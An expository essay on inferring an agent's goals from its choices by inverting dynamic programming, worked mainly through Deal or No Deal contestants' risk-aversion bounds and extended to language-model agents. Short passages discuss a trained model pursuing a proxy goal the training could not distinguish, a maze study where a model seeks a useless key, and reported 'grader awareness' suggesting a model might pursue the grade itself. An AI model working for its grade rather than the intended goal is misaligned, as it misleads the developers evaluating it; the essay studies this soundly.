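# Inferring an AI agent's goals from its choices by inverting dynamic programming

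## The inference problem and its basic terms

An observer has a record of an agent's choices and wants to know what goal the agent was pursuing. The agent may be a person deciding whether to sell a lottery ticket or a language model working on a programming task. The observer sees only the situations and the actions, and has to infer the goal from them.

Economists and computer scientists have both built methods for inferring an agent's goals from its choices, called dynamic discrete choice in economics and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in computer science. IRL infers a reward function, which scores situations and actions, from observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they use largely the same mathematics. Both fields assume that the agent acts to maximise its expected total reward, given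 its beliefs about what its actions lead to. The researcher then looks for rewards that would produce the recorded behaviour.

The forward problem is to find the best actions for a known goal. The standard method is dynamic programming, which solves a sequence of decisions from the last to the first. Inverting dynamic programming means starting with the actions and finding which goals would make them optimal. A television game show offers an unusually clear example.

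### A game with two possible actions

The game show *Deal or No Deal* began in the Netherlands in 2002. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008) studied the decisions of 151 contestants in the Dutch, German and US editions. They remarked that the show could almost pass for an economics experiment.

In the Dutch edition, 26 closed briefcases hold 26 known amounts of money, from €0.01 to €5,000,000, in random order. The contestant picks one case, which stays shut until the end. She then opens six of the other 25, and everyone sees which prizes are gone. A "banker" offers her a sure sum for her own case. If she accepts ("Deal"), she takes the money and the game ends. If she refuses ("No Deal"), she opens five more cases and gets a new offer. The following rounds remove 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 cases, so at the ninth offer only two prizes remain, one of them in her case.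 If she refuses that offer too, she wins whatever her case contains.

The offers follow a pattern that regular viewers can learn. The first one is usually below 10 percent of the average remaining prize, and the percentage climbs towards 100 in the later rounds. The offers give no hint about the contestant's own case, because the banker does not know what is in it. (In the daily Italian, French and Spanish versions the banker does know, and Post and colleagues left those versions out.)

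This is a stopping problem: a sequence of decisions in which the agent either takes what is on offer and ends, or continues. At each offer the contestant compares the value of the money on the table with the continuation value, meaning the expected utility of going on and choosing well afterwards. The continuation value is what makes single choices hard to read. Korsos and Polson (2011), in *Analyzing Risky Choices*, who solved the game backward to put bounds on contestants' risk aversion, reprint the record of a Dutch contestant named Frank. In the first round Frank refused €17,000 when the average remaining prize was €383,427. That looks daring, but a cautious person might well have done the same, since the offers normally improve. (Frank's did not. After an unlucky second round the banker offered €8,000.)

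### Risk aversion as a single number

A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for the agent. When outcomes are uncertain, an option's expected utility is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Under expected utility theory, the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. An agent is risk-averse if it prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payout.

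Korsos and Polson use the power utility function:

u(x) = (x^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ)

Here x is an amount of money and γ is the risk aversion coefficient. At γ = 0 the agent is risk-neutral and cares only about the average payout. Above 0 it is risk-averse, and below 0 it is risk-seeking. At γ = 1 the formula gives zero divided by zero, so its limit, the natural logarithm ln x, replaces it.

Consider a coin toss that pays €100 or €400. With γ = 2, the utilities of the two prizes are 0.99 and 0.9975. Their average, 0.99375, is the utility of €160, so an agent with γ = 2 would be just as happy with €160 in hand. The same calculation for the other values gives:

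| γ | Utility of x | Sure sum worth as much as the gamble | Response to an offer of €180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x − 1 | €250 | refuse |
| 1 | ln x | €200 | refuse |
| 2 | 1 − 1/x | €160 | accept |

A risk-seeking agent with γ = −1 would want about €292 before giving up the toss.

The last column already allows a small inversion. If the model is right, someone who refuses €180 cannot have a γ above the break-even point of about 1.45. The refusal therefore rules out γ = 2 but is consistent with any value below the break-even point.

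Under power utility, attitudes to risk do not depend on the scale of the stakes. Multiplying both prizes by 1,000 also multiplies the sure sums in the table by 1,000. Post and colleagues thought this too restrictive for a game whose prizes run from cents to millions, so they used a more flexible function with three unknown parameters.

### Policies, rewards and what training produces

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities of acting, in each situation. "Refuse any offer below 80 percent of the average remaining prize" is a policy for *Deal or No Deal*. A reward function scores states and actions, and the observer assumes that the agent maximises the total reward. Later rewards often count for less in that total, and the discount factor δ is the weight on a reward one step later. In the game show, a state consists of the round, the remaining prizes and the current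 offer. The reward for each refusal is zero, the reward for the final payout is its utility, and δ is 1 because a delay of a few minutes doesn't matter to contestants.

One way to get a policy is to write down the reward function and solve for the best actions. Another is to train a model, which produces a learned policy.

Developers train a language model in two main phases. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, after which it can continue almost any kind of writing. Further training shapes how the model responds. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests. The developer makes the model into an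 agent by connecting it to software that carries out its outputs as actions and returns the results as text.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic outlines this sequence. It pretrained the models on internet text, other datasets and material generated by other models. It then trained them substantially further, aiming for an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in the company's published constitution.

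That aim belongs to the developer, and the training reward is the score used to carry it out. What the trained model pursues is a separate question. In the minimal sense used here, a model pursues a goal to the extent that the goal explains its choices across situations, including ones that never came up in training. After training, the reward is normally no longer used, and the weights it helped shape determine what the model does.

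Suppose a developer trains a model on *Deal or No Deal* with one point of reward per euro won, and with a banker who never offers more than the average remaining prize. Refusing every offer is then an optimal policy, because a player who goes to the end wins that average in expectation. A model that has learned to refuse every offer might be pursuing euros. It might just as well be pursuing long games, and training could not have told the two apart, since both goals lead to the same refusals and the same score. They come apart only when an offer exceeds the average. Frank faced such an offer in round nine: €6,000 in hand, or an even chance of €10 and €10,000, which is worth €5,005 on average. A model pursuing euros would accept. A model pursuing long games would refuse, as Frank did. (Frank's case held €10.)

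A model's behaviour may also tend towards something other than the goal given in its prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B in small grid mazes and told it to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, so the key was useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. The effect was modest, since about 97 percent of all its moves were optimal. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that it came from associations learned in training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. We cannot tell from the moves alone whether to call this a second, weaker goal or merely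 a habit.

A model might also pursue the grade itself. Anthropic's system card reports that "grader awareness", which its researchers looked for in the model's internal activity, increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. Being aware of a grader is not the same as working for the grade, but it is one reason to distinguish the training reward from the goal the model pursues.

### Identification and the feasible set

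The feasible set contains all the goals consistent with the observed choices under the stated assumptions. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes it as the set of all objectives that the observed agent may be optimising. After the agent refuses €180, the feasible set consists of every γ below about 1.45. For the model that refuses every offer, the set includes both euros and long games as possible goals.

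Some differences between the utility functions that fit an agent's choices have no practical effect. For example, multiplying a utility function by ten changes no optimal choice, so we cannot infer its scale from choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) fixes the scale by allowing only reward functions whose values are non-negative and add up to one. Other differences matter a great deal, such as whether the agent values euros or long games.

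Identification is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one goal. An observer who watches the same person refuse €180 for the same coin toss a thousand times learns no more about γ than from the first refusal. If the observer can vary the offer, they will find the point where refusals turn into acceptances, and with it the exact value of γ. More data of the same kind therefore helps when the set of candidate goals is wide because the record is short, but not when that kind of data cannot separate the candidates.

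In Rawat and Rust's general statement of the problem, rewards, beliefs and a discount factor together determine a policy. The identification problem is whether an observer can recover a unique combination of the three from the policy. Without further restrictions this is impossible, even for an observer who knows the policy perfectly.

An observer may not need a unique answer, though. Every agent with γ below 1.45 would also refuse €150 for the coin toss, so the observer can predict that refusal without narrowing γ further. The observer can't predict the response to an offer of €220, because an agent with γ = 0 refuses it and one with γ = 1 accepts it. Rawat and Rust point to similar results for much larger models, where some predictions about new circumstances hold across the whole feasible set and others depend on which member is the true one.

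### What the observer has to supply

To invert a record of choices, the observer must supply the agent's beliefs, its choice rule and the family of possible goals, and must assume that the goal stays constant, because the record does not contain this information. Post and colleagues speak of "joint hypothesis" problems, because choices test a claim about preferences only together with the other assumptions.

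Beliefs matter because the same action can follow from different goals if the agent expects different things. Post and colleagues give the example of investors who demanded an extra return of 7 percent a year for holding shares. They may have been very averse to risk, or they may have feared catastrophes that never happened. The game show largely removes this difficulty. When 20 prizes remain and the contestant has to open five cases, there are 15,504 possible sets of remaining prizes, all equally likely, and a simple formula accounts for roughly 95 percent of the variation in the next offer. The observer can therefore assume that the contestant used the correct probabilities, though the contestant may not have.

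With an AI agent, the observer has to specify a world model, which is what the agent expects its actions to lead to. These expectations may be wrong. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, many combinations of world model and goal fit the same behaviour. Knowing one helps the observer infer the other. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis players, who almost certainly want to win, so their choice of where to serve reveals what they believe about their chances. For language models, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that both the beliefs and the goals are often uncertain.

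A choice rule is the observer's assumption about how beliefs and goals produce actions. Under the strictest rule, exact optimality, a single refusal of €180 rules out γ = 2. If the observer allows for random errors, the same refusal only makes γ = 2 less likely. The rule also specifies how far ahead the agent looks. Post and colleagues noticed that contestants tend to talk about playing "just one more round", so their main analysis assumes that a contestant compares the current offer with the next one and ignores everything after it. They added random errors that are larger for harder decisions. They then repeated the estimates assuming that contestants plan through to the end of the game, and the results did not change materially.

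The family of possible goals is the list of candidates that the inversion searches, and the inversion can only return a goal from that list. With power utility, the list has one goal for each value of γ, and all of them concern money. If a contestant refuses good offers because she enjoys being on television, searching this list will return an unusually low γ, which may fit her choices well. Korsos and Polson consider such enjoyment as an explanation for some final-round refusals. A language-model agent has no obvious counterpart to euros, so the observer has to decide whether the list includes passing the tests, following the instruction, pleasing the user, getting a high grade, or some mixture of these.

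The observer can combine choices only if the goal stays constant. Suppose the person who refused €180 on Monday accepts €220 for the same coin toss on Tuesday. The refusal puts γ below about 1.45 and the acceptance puts it above about 0.6, so γ lies between those values if it was the same on both days. Otherwise, each choice bounds γ only for its own day, and the observer can't predict what the person will do on Wednesday. In the game show, the assumption has to hold for at most nine decisions by one person within a single game, whereas for an AI agent it has to hold across different prompts and tasks, and from a developer's tests to ordinary use.

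## Solving the game backward and turning choices into bounds

Korsos and Polson first fix a value of γ and work out what a contestant with that γ would do at every offer. They then keep the values of γ for which these choices match a real contestant's. The first step takes most of the effort, because it requires knowing how much refusing an offer is worth.

### The value of refusing

Let s be the set of prizes still in play and B(s) the banker's offer when those prizes remain. A contestant who accepts the offer gets utility u(B(s)). If she refuses, her utility is uncertain and depends on which cases she opens next, the offers that follow, and how she responds to them.

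At the last offer the difficulty disappears. Only two prizes remain, x and y, and refusing means an even chance of each, so it is worth ½u(x) + ½u(y). The observer can compare this with the utility of the offer and write down the better option for every pair of prizes that might be left. One round earlier, refusing leads to one of those pairs, and the observer already knows what each pair is worth. The same step then works for the round before that, and so on back to the first offer. In general:

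value of accepting at s = u(B(s))

value of continuing at s = average, over the possible next states s′, of the larger of the two values at s′

This is a form of the Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman, the mathematician who developed dynamic programming. Taking the larger of the two values is important because a contestant who refuses one offer can still accept a later one, so she never has to play on from a bad position if the banker will pay her to leave it.

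Korsos and Polson call their technique Q-learning, although it is exact backward induction and involves no learning. A Q-value is the expected total utility of taking a given action now and choosing optimally afterwards, so the two values above are the Q-values of "Deal" and "No Deal". Q-learning usually refers to an algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, in which an agent that doesn't know the odds estimates Q-values from repeated trials. Korsos and Polson know the odds, since each remaining case is equally likely to hold any remaining prize, so, as they point out, they can calculate the Q-values directly without Watkins's algorithm.

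### Three prizes and an offer of $241.25

Their main example has three prizes left: $750, $500 and $25. They calculate the offers with a formula from the online version of the American show. With three prizes left, the banker offers 30.5 percent of the largest plus half of the smallest, which comes to $241.25. With two left, he offers 35.5 percent of the larger plus half of the smaller.

Suppose a contestant has logarithmic utility (γ = 1). If she refuses, she opens one case, and three pairs of prizes are equally likely to remain. The table shows what she would do with each pair. "Worth of playing on" is the sure sum she would value as much as the gamble between the two prizes.

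| Prizes left | Next offer | Worth of playing on | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750 and $500 | $516.25 | $612.37 | refuse |
| $750 and $25 | $278.75 | $136.93 | accept |
| $500 and $25 | $190.00 | $111.80 | accept |

Refusing $241.25 therefore gives her equal chances of something worth $612.37, $278.75 or $190. Their logarithms are 6.417, 5.630 and 5.247, which average 5.765, the logarithm of about 319. Continuing is therefore worth about $319 to her, roughly a third more than the offer, so she should refuse.

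Suppose instead that refusing committed her to play to the end. With logarithmic utility, she would value equal chances of $750, $500 and $25 at only $211, so she should take the $241.25. The difference between $211 and $319 comes from the chance to accept a later offer. An observer who ignored that chance would treat her decision as a choice between $241.25 and the three prizes, and would wrongly infer from her refusal that her γ was below about 0.88.

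To find the correct bound, we repeat the backward calculation for other values of γ:

| γ | Worth of continuing | Response to $241.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $425 | refuse |
| 1 | $319 | refuse |
| 2 | $285 | refuse |
| 3 | $263 | refuse |
| 4 | $248 | refuse |
| 5 | $238 | accept |

Continuing is worth as much as the offer when γ = 4.596. If the model is right, a contestant who says "No Deal" here has a γ below 4.596.

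The contestant's plan for the next round also changes with γ, so the formula behind the table is piecewise. Below γ = 0.4398, she would refuse every later offer. Between 0.4398 and 0.4825, she would accept $278.75 with $750 and $25 left, but refuse $190 with $500 and $25 left. Above 0.4825, she would accept both. (Korsos and Polson print these two thresholds as 0.5602 and 0.5175, which are the values of 1 − γ, but the error doesn't affect the final bound.) With $750 and $500 left, she would refuse $516.25 at any γ below about 22.7, which is far above the values that matter here.

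The figure of 4.596 is not much use as a measurement. Someone with that γ would value an even chance of €100 or €400 at just €121. The refusal rules out only people more cautious than that, and hardly anyone is. Korsos and Polson take from the example the rule of thumb that a player should keep going as long as two large prizes remain. Since almost everyone should keep going in that situation, seeing someone do so reveals little about how cautious they are.

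### Susanne's eighth round

A closer decision gives a tighter bound. By round eight, Susanne, a contestant in the German edition, had three prizes left: €1,000, €100,000 and €150,000. She refused the banker's offer of €75,300, which was 90 percent of the average of those prizes.

To value that refusal, the observer needs the offers she might have received in round nine. Only one was made. She opened the case with €1,000, and the banker offered €125,000, exactly the average of the other two prizes. Korsos and Polson assume that the banker would have offered the average for the other pairs as well. The bound is only as reliable as this guess about what she expected. Under this assumption, the three possible offers are €50,500, €75,500 and €125,000.

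Anyone with γ above zero prefers the average of two prizes to a gamble between them, so a risk-averse Susanne would have accepted any of these. For her, refusing €75,300 amounts to drawing one of the three offers at random. With γ = 1 the draw is worth about €78,100, and she should refuse. With γ = 2 it is worth about €73,100, and she should accept. The break-even value solves

(50,500^(1−γ) + 75,500^(1−γ) + 125,000^(1−γ)) / 3 = 75,300^(1−γ)

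and comes to 1.541. Her refusal therefore puts γ below 1.541.

Her other refusals before the last round don't tighten the bound from round eight. In round seven she turned down €46,000 with four prizes left (the three above and one of 50 cents). The same method, with round-eight offers at 90 percent of the average, puts γ below about 2.85. Korsos and Polson expect still earlier rounds to be even less informative, since the banker's first offers are so poor that only an extremely cautious person would take one. No γ above zero can explain her final refusal, of the €125,000, and Korsos and Polson treat it separately.

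### Why one choice gives one bound

Susanne refused every offer, so all of her bounds on γ are upper bounds. Refusing is the risky option, so a refusal shows that a contestant isn't too cautious to continue, but a risk-neutral or reckless person would have refused too. Only an acceptance can rule out low values of γ. An acceptance also ends the game, so each contestant supplies at most one lower bound, from her last decision. If Susanne had taken the €75,300, that choice and her refusal in round seven would have shown that her γ was between 1.541 and 2.85.

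The method also relies on each choice dividing the possible values of γ at a single point, with refusal optimal below it and acceptance optimal above it. We can show that this holds for this game. Given the banker's rule for making offers, any plan for playing on, such as "refuse now, then accept anything above €70,000", amounts to a gamble over final payouts. A higher γ lowers the sure sum that any such gamble is worth to the contestant. Continuing is worth as much as the best available plan, so its value also falls as γ rises. The offer stays the same, as long as the banker doesn't adjust it to the contestant's risk aversion, so the value of continuing can cross it only once.

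Choices don't always put a single upper or lower bound on other parameters. Suppose an observer wants to learn an agent's discount factor δ, and sees it turn down a project that costs 100 now, pays 250 one step later and costs another 154 a step after that, like a mine that its owner has to clean up afterwards. The project is worth −100 + 250δ − 154δ², which is positive only when δ lies between about 0.71 and 0.91. A very impatient agent rejects it because the payment comes too late, and a very patient one because it barely discounts the clean-up bill. The refusal therefore leaves two separate ranges of δ, one at each end. An observer who inverts a new kind of decision has to check first whether a choice can leave separate ranges like these, for instance by solving the problem at many values of the parameter and looking at where the best choice changes.

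When each choice does make a single cut, combining them is simple. The smallest upper bound and the lower bound, if there is one, mark the ends of the feasible set. Sometimes the lower bound is above the smallest upper bound, and no single γ fits. For example, a contestant might refuse an offer that anyone with γ above 1 should take, then two rounds later accept one that only a person with γ above 2 should take. Gee (2007), in *Risky Choice and Type-Uncertainty in "Deal or No Deal?"*, examined 129 episodes of the British show and found such contradictions for at least one contestant in five. Gee's statistical estimates also suggest that contestants found the choices hard even when the offer was well above or below the point where they should have been indifferent. Exact bounds don't allow for such mistakes, so one careless decision can empty the feasible set or, less visibly, cut it in the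 wrong place.

### Does risk aversion change with luck?

Combining bounds from several rounds assumes that γ stays the same throughout the game. Post and colleagues concluded that it changes, arguing that contestants become less risk-averse after both bad and good luck.

Their evidence comes from comparing contestants with different histories. In each round they classed a contestant as a loser if her average remaining prize would be in the lowest third even after she opened the case with the smallest prize, and as a winner if it would be in the highest third even after she opened the case with the largest. Everyone else was neutral. The table gives the share of decisions from round two onwards in which the contestant accepted the offer.

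| Edition | Losers | Neutral | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 14% | 31% | 25% |
| German | 3% | 17% | 13% |
| US | 8% | 18% | 14% |

In all three countries, losers accepted offers least often, even though the banker tended to make them more generous ones. Many turned down offers above the average remaining prize.

Winners accepted offers less often than neutral contestants. This counts against explaining the losers' behaviour by their smaller stakes, because if people take more risks with small sums than with large ones, winners should have accepted more often. Post and colleagues also tested the effect of stakes directly. They had students play the game in a lecture hall, with a host and an audience, for the Dutch prizes divided by 10,000. Another group of students played for ten times as much. On average both groups stopped in round 6.9, and the best offers they refused were almost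 the same percentage of the average prize. Luck still affected choices within the small-stakes game, as it had on television. Losers accepted 3 percent of offers, neutral players 21 percent and winners 19 percent.

To account for the pattern, Post and colleagues turned to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed in the 1970s. In this theory people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Losses hurt more than equal gains please, and people who see only losses ahead tend to gamble. Post and colleagues suggested that a contestant's reference point lags behind her luck. They illustrated this with an even chance of €25,000 or €75,000, using standard values for the theory's parameters:

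- Someone whose reference point is €50,000 would give up the gamble for €44,169.
- Someone who has just lost a fortune, and still thinks of €75,000 as breaking even, would want €52,255, more than the gamble pays on average.
- Someone who expected little, and counts anything above €25,000 as a gain, would want €47,745.

In the Dutch data, a model of this kind correctly predicted 85 percent of decisions, compared with 76 percent for expected utility with a fixed utility function, but it also had two more adjustable parameters. Post and colleagues did not declare either theory better, because a sufficiently unusual utility function that depended on past luck could also fit the choices.

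Korsos and Polson reply that a contestant may refuse an offer because continuing is worth a lot, even if his risk aversion hasn't fallen. In the eighth round, for example, Frank had €10, €20 and €10,000 left after a run of bad luck, and refused €3,500, which was 5 percent more than the average prize. The banker's offers to him had been rising as a share of the average, and the next one was 120 percent. If Frank saw that coming, continuing gave him two chances in three of an offer of about €6,000, and refusing was the right choice for any γ below about 0.26. That range includes mild risk aversion, so a mildly cautious man could have refused, although the refusal taken alone looks like a taste for gambling.

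They also point out that the lowest upper bound on γ can only fall as a game goes on, even if γ itself stays constant. A constant γ below the lowest bound fits every refusal. We could detect a fall in risk aversion only if an acceptance were followed by a bolder choice, but there are no choices after an acceptance. A single game can therefore show a rise in γ, as in Gee's contradictory cases, but never a fall. Korsos and Polson conclude that Frank's and Susanne's choices are consistent with constant risk aversion, except for their refusals in the last round.

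This is convincing for two contestants but less so for the other 149, because Post and colleagues mainly compare groups of people, and a constant γ for each person doesn't explain why losers as a group accept so much less often. Continuation values could explain it only if they were systematically higher for losers and winners, but Post and colleagues' estimates hardly changed when they allowed for full planning.

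The last round offers a cleaner test because continuing means an even chance of two prizes, with no later offers to wait for. Across the three editions in Post and colleagues' data, 39 contestants reached this round, the ninth. Of the 13 losers, 5 accepted the final offer, compared with 8 of the 13 neutral contestants and 7 of the 13 winners. The differences are in the direction Post and colleagues would predict, but they would disappear if a couple of contestants had chosen differently. Accounting for the continuation value therefore removes some of the evidence that luck changes risk aversion, but probably not all of it, and too few contestants reached the rounds where it plays no part to settle the question.

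### Estimates from larger samples

Bounds for one contestant are usually wide, but de Roos and Sarafidis (2010) calculated them for each of 399 contestants in the Australian show and found that people differed considerably (*Decision making under risk in Deal or No Deal*).

They also fitted a statistical model of the whole sequence of decisions. This kind of model keeps the backward calculation but allows for random errors, so that a contestant usually but not always picks the better option. The researcher then looks for the γ that makes the recorded choices most probable. Unlike the bounds, this method gives an answer even when a contestant's choices are inconsistent with each other, but it requires an extra assumption about what the errors look like.

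Bombardini and Trebbi (2005), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, used the same general approach for the Italian show. They found an average γ of about 1, so logarithmic utility describes the typical contestant fairly well. The standard deviation was also about 1, so a γ near 0 or 2 was not unusual. When the stakes were small, contestants behaved as if they were nearly risk-neutral.

The bound on γ can depend heavily on whether we count the money a person already has. In one of their examples, a housekeeper from Vasto had two prizes left, €1 and €100,000, and refused an offer of €33,000. If we treat the two prizes as equally likely and apply power utility to the prize money alone, her refusal puts γ below about 0.38. If she instead thought of the prize as an addition to €25,000 she already had, she was choosing between a certain €58,000 and an even chance of €25,001 or €125,000.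 The worst outcome is then much less severe, so a more cautious person could have refused, and the bound rises to about 0.89.

The published averages change in the same way. Gee reports figures from the Australian and Italian studies with and without a year's labour income counted as wealth. These figures appear below, next to Gee's own estimate for Britain.

| Edition | γ, prize money only | γ, with a year's income added |
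|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.45 to 0.66 | 1.8 to 3.2 |
| Italy | 0.5 | 1.09 |
| Britain | about 0.6 | |

When the researchers count only the prize money, the estimates for the three countries are surprisingly close. When they add income, the Australian estimates are roughly two to three times the Italian one. A value of γ therefore means little unless we know what the researcher counted as x in u(x). Susanne's bound of 1.541 belongs in the first column, and an average contestant from any of the three countries would also have refused the €75,300.

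All of these estimates assume a particular shape for the utility function. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2026), in *Bounding risk aversion*, show how to avoid this assumption. They study people who divide a budget between claims that pay out in different circumstances, such as a coin landing heads or tails. Suppose the heads claim costs twice as much as the tails claim, and the buyer takes twice as many tails claims as heads claims. Someone with power utility and γ = 1 would make this choice. Suppose the same person later has a larger budget and, at the same prices, buys only 1.41 times as many tails claims as heads claims. Someone with power utility and γ = 2 would choose this. No constant γ fits both purchases, but a utility function whose risk aversion rises from 1 to 2 as the sums get larger could.

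Demuynck and Hjertstrand's method finds the narrowest range of risk aversion that can explain all of a person's purchases. If the range shrinks to a point, a power utility function fits perfectly. Otherwise, the range's width measures how far the person departs from constant risk aversion. They applied the method to data from a large experiment and found narrow ranges for the vast majority of participants, many with upper ends below 2. So far the method covers one-off purchases. Applying it to a stopping problem would also require the continuation value, which depends on the unknown utility function.

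### A coding agent that stops checking

The same reasoning applies whenever an AI agent must choose between finishing and continuing. Suppose a coding agent has written a fix for a bug. If it submits the fix now, the chance of success is 0.80. It can also spend five minutes on a round of checks and repairs, which would raise the chance to 0.90. A second five-minute round would raise it to 0.93, and further rounds would add nothing. The agent does one round and then submits.

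To invert these choices, the observer needs a family of goals. A simple one assumes that the agent values success and dislikes spending time. Let success be worth 1, failure 0, and each minute cost c. The unknown is c, the cost of a minute as a fraction of the value of success. (Only this ratio can be recovered, for the same reason that we can't recover the scale of a utility function.)

We start with the agent's last choice. After one round of checking, submitting was worth 0.90 and a second round was worth 0.93 − 5c. The agent submitted, so 5c is at least 0.03 and c is at least 0.006. Before the first round, submitting was worth 0.80 and checking was worth 0.90 − 5c, given that the agent would stop afterwards. The agent checked, so 5c is at most 0.10 and c is at most 0.02. The agent therefore values a minute at between 0.6 and 2 percent of the value of success.

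As in the game show, continuing gives an upper bound and stopping gives a lower one. The coding agent's record provides both bounds because the agent ended the run by choosing to submit. If a time limit had ended the run during checking, we would have only the upper bound, as with Susanne.

The continuation value matters here too, because we can't interpret a decision to stop without knowing everything the agent could have gone on to do. Suppose a third round could have raised the chance of success from 0.93 to 0.99. By stopping at 0.90, the agent passed up a gain of 0.09 for ten minutes' work, so c must be at least 0.009. An observer who looked only at the next round would have reported a lower bound of 0.006.

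A developer who can set an agent's tasks has a large advantage over someone watching a game show, where the banker decides which offers Susanne gets and many of them are uninformative. The developer can choose the value of c at which the next task divides the range. If a round of checks takes eight minutes and raises the chance of success from 0.80 to 0.90, with no further rounds available, then an agent that runs it has a c of at most 0.0125, and an agent that skips it has a c of at least 0.0125. Either choice narrows the current range for c, 0.006 to 0.02, by about half.

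The developer can also test whether the family of goals was right. Suppose the only available round takes twenty minutes and again raises the chance from 0.80 to 0.90. For every c in the original range, the agent should skip it, since even at 0.006 a minute the time penalty would be 0.12, which is more than the gain of 0.10. An agent that has learned to run its checks once before submitting would run them anyway. That choice would require c to be at most 0.005, which contradicts the earlier lower bound of 0.006 and leaves the feasible set empty. The first record, with one five-minute round and then a submission, fits both this agent and one that weighs time against success.

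## What the agent believes will happen next

Korsos and Polson's bound of 1.541 on Susanne's γ assumes that she expected the round-nine offer to be 100 percent of the average remaining prize, the percentage she later received. She couldn't have known that figure when she refused €75,300. A contestant who expects a lower offer in the next round has less reason to refuse, so if Susanne expected less, her refusal implies a greater willingness to take risks.

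### Recomputing the bounds for Susanne and Frank

The offer Susanne refused in round eight was 90 percent of the average prize. If she expected 90 percent again, her three possible offers were €45,450, €67,950 and €112,500, which average €75,300, the same as the offer she refused. Opening a case at random does not change the expected average prize, so if the banker's percentage stays the same, the next offer will on average equal the present one. A risk-averse contestant who planned to accept the next offer, whatever it was, would be taking a risk without raising the offer she could expect.

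Susanne still had one reason to continue. If the €1,000 disappeared, she could refuse €112,500 and play for the €100,000 or €150,000. With either of the other two pairs she would accept. The break-even value solves

(45,450^(1−γ) + 67,950^(1−γ) + ½·100,000^(1−γ) + ½·150,000^(1−γ)) / 3 = 75,300^(1−γ)

and comes to about 0.56, little more than a third of the original bound.

Frank's refusal of €3,500 in round eight, with €10, €20 and €10,000 left, is even more sensitive. If he expected 120 percent next, his possible offers were about €18, €6,006 and €6,012. The break-even value solves

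(18^(1−γ) + 6,006^(1−γ) + 6,012^(1−γ)) / 3 = 3,500^(1−γ)

which gives the earlier bound of about 0.26. If he expected 105 percent again, as in round eight, the possible offers were about €16, €5,240 and €5,245. These average €3,500, and since each is above the average of its two prizes, a risk-averse player gains nothing from being able to refuse them. Only a γ of 0 or less then fits his choice.

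| Contestant | Next offer expected, as a share of the average prize | Highest γ that fits the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Susanne | 90% (no change) | 0.56 |
| Susanne | 95% | 0.95 |
| Susanne | 100% (the actual figure) | 1.54 |
| Susanne | 107% (the last rise repeated) | 2.63 |
| Frank | 105% (no change) | 0 |
| Frank | 110% | 0.11 |
| Frank | 120% (the actual figure) | 0.26 |

The "no change" rows are the least plausible, because both contestants had seen the percentage rise in every round, Susanne from 11 to 90 and Frank from 4 to 105. But the rises were uneven (Frank's last two were 22 and 9 points), and the record doesn't show how either contestant extrapolated. For Susanne, a range of roughly 1 to 2.6 is a fairer summary than 1.541.

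Conversely, if we knew from another source that Susanne had γ = 1, her refusal would show that she expected at least 96 percent in the next round.

### A banker who learns from refusals

Assumptions about which offers contestants expect also make a large difference to the bounds on γ across a whole sample. For each round of the British show, Gee fitted a straight line relating the offer to the average remaining prize. The fit accounted for 36 percent of the variation in offers in the first round and 96 percent in the sixth and last, so late offers were much easier to predict. The average upper bound on γ was 0.47 if contestants ignored future offers and thought only about the remaining prizes, and 1.08 if they expected offers to follow the fitted lines.

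Gee then asked why offers rise, and modelled the banker as a player with his own aims. This banker wants to pay out as little as possible but doesn't know how risk-averse the contestant is. When she refuses an offer, he infers that she isn't one of the more cautious contestants who would have accepted it, and he makes a relatively more generous offer in the next round. A contestant who foresees this may refuse an offer even if she would prefer it to playing on to the end, because refusing makes her look bolder and gets her a better offer. Each round still has a single cut-off in risk aversion, and everyone more cautious than that accepts. But the observer can't locate the cut-off without knowing what the contestant thinks the banker has concluded about her.

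In Gee's model, the banker never offers more than the average prize in the last round, since he would rather let the contestant open her case. If Frank had believed he faced such a banker, he would have expected at most 100 percent of the average prize in round nine, and his refusal of €3,500 would put his γ below about −0.04. The real banker then offered 120 percent, so he can't have been trying only to save money. Gee suggests that the producers also adjust offers to make the show more exciting.

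### An agent whose expectations are hidden

The observer and the contestant can both study the pattern in a banker's offers. But an AI agent's expectations come from its training and its prompt. The observer doesn't see those expectations, and usually doesn't see the training data either.

The previous section's lower bound of 0.006 on the coding agent's cost per minute depends on the assumption that the agent knew a second round of checks would raise its chance of success from 0.90 to 0.93. If the agent expected the second round to raise its chance only to 0.905, the lower bound falls to 0.001. The agent's later choice to run a twenty-minute check required a cost of at most 0.005, which left the feasible set empty under the original bound. With the new bound, any cost between 0.001 and 0.005 explains both choices. The agent's apparently fixed habit of checking once could equally be a sensible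 trade-off based on a wrong belief about second checks.

In this example, a mistake about the agent's beliefs shifts the bound by an amount we can calculate, because the family of goals has only one unknown. If the observer allows any reward function, tiny mistakes can cause much larger errors. Suppose an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability. Adding a million points to the reward for reaching the first room and subtracting a million from the reward for the second leaves the action's expected reward unchanged, so the agent's choices fit both reward functions equally well. If the agent actually puts the chance of the first room at 50.1 percent, the same change adds 2,000 points to the action's expected reward, which may be enough to reverse the agent's choice.

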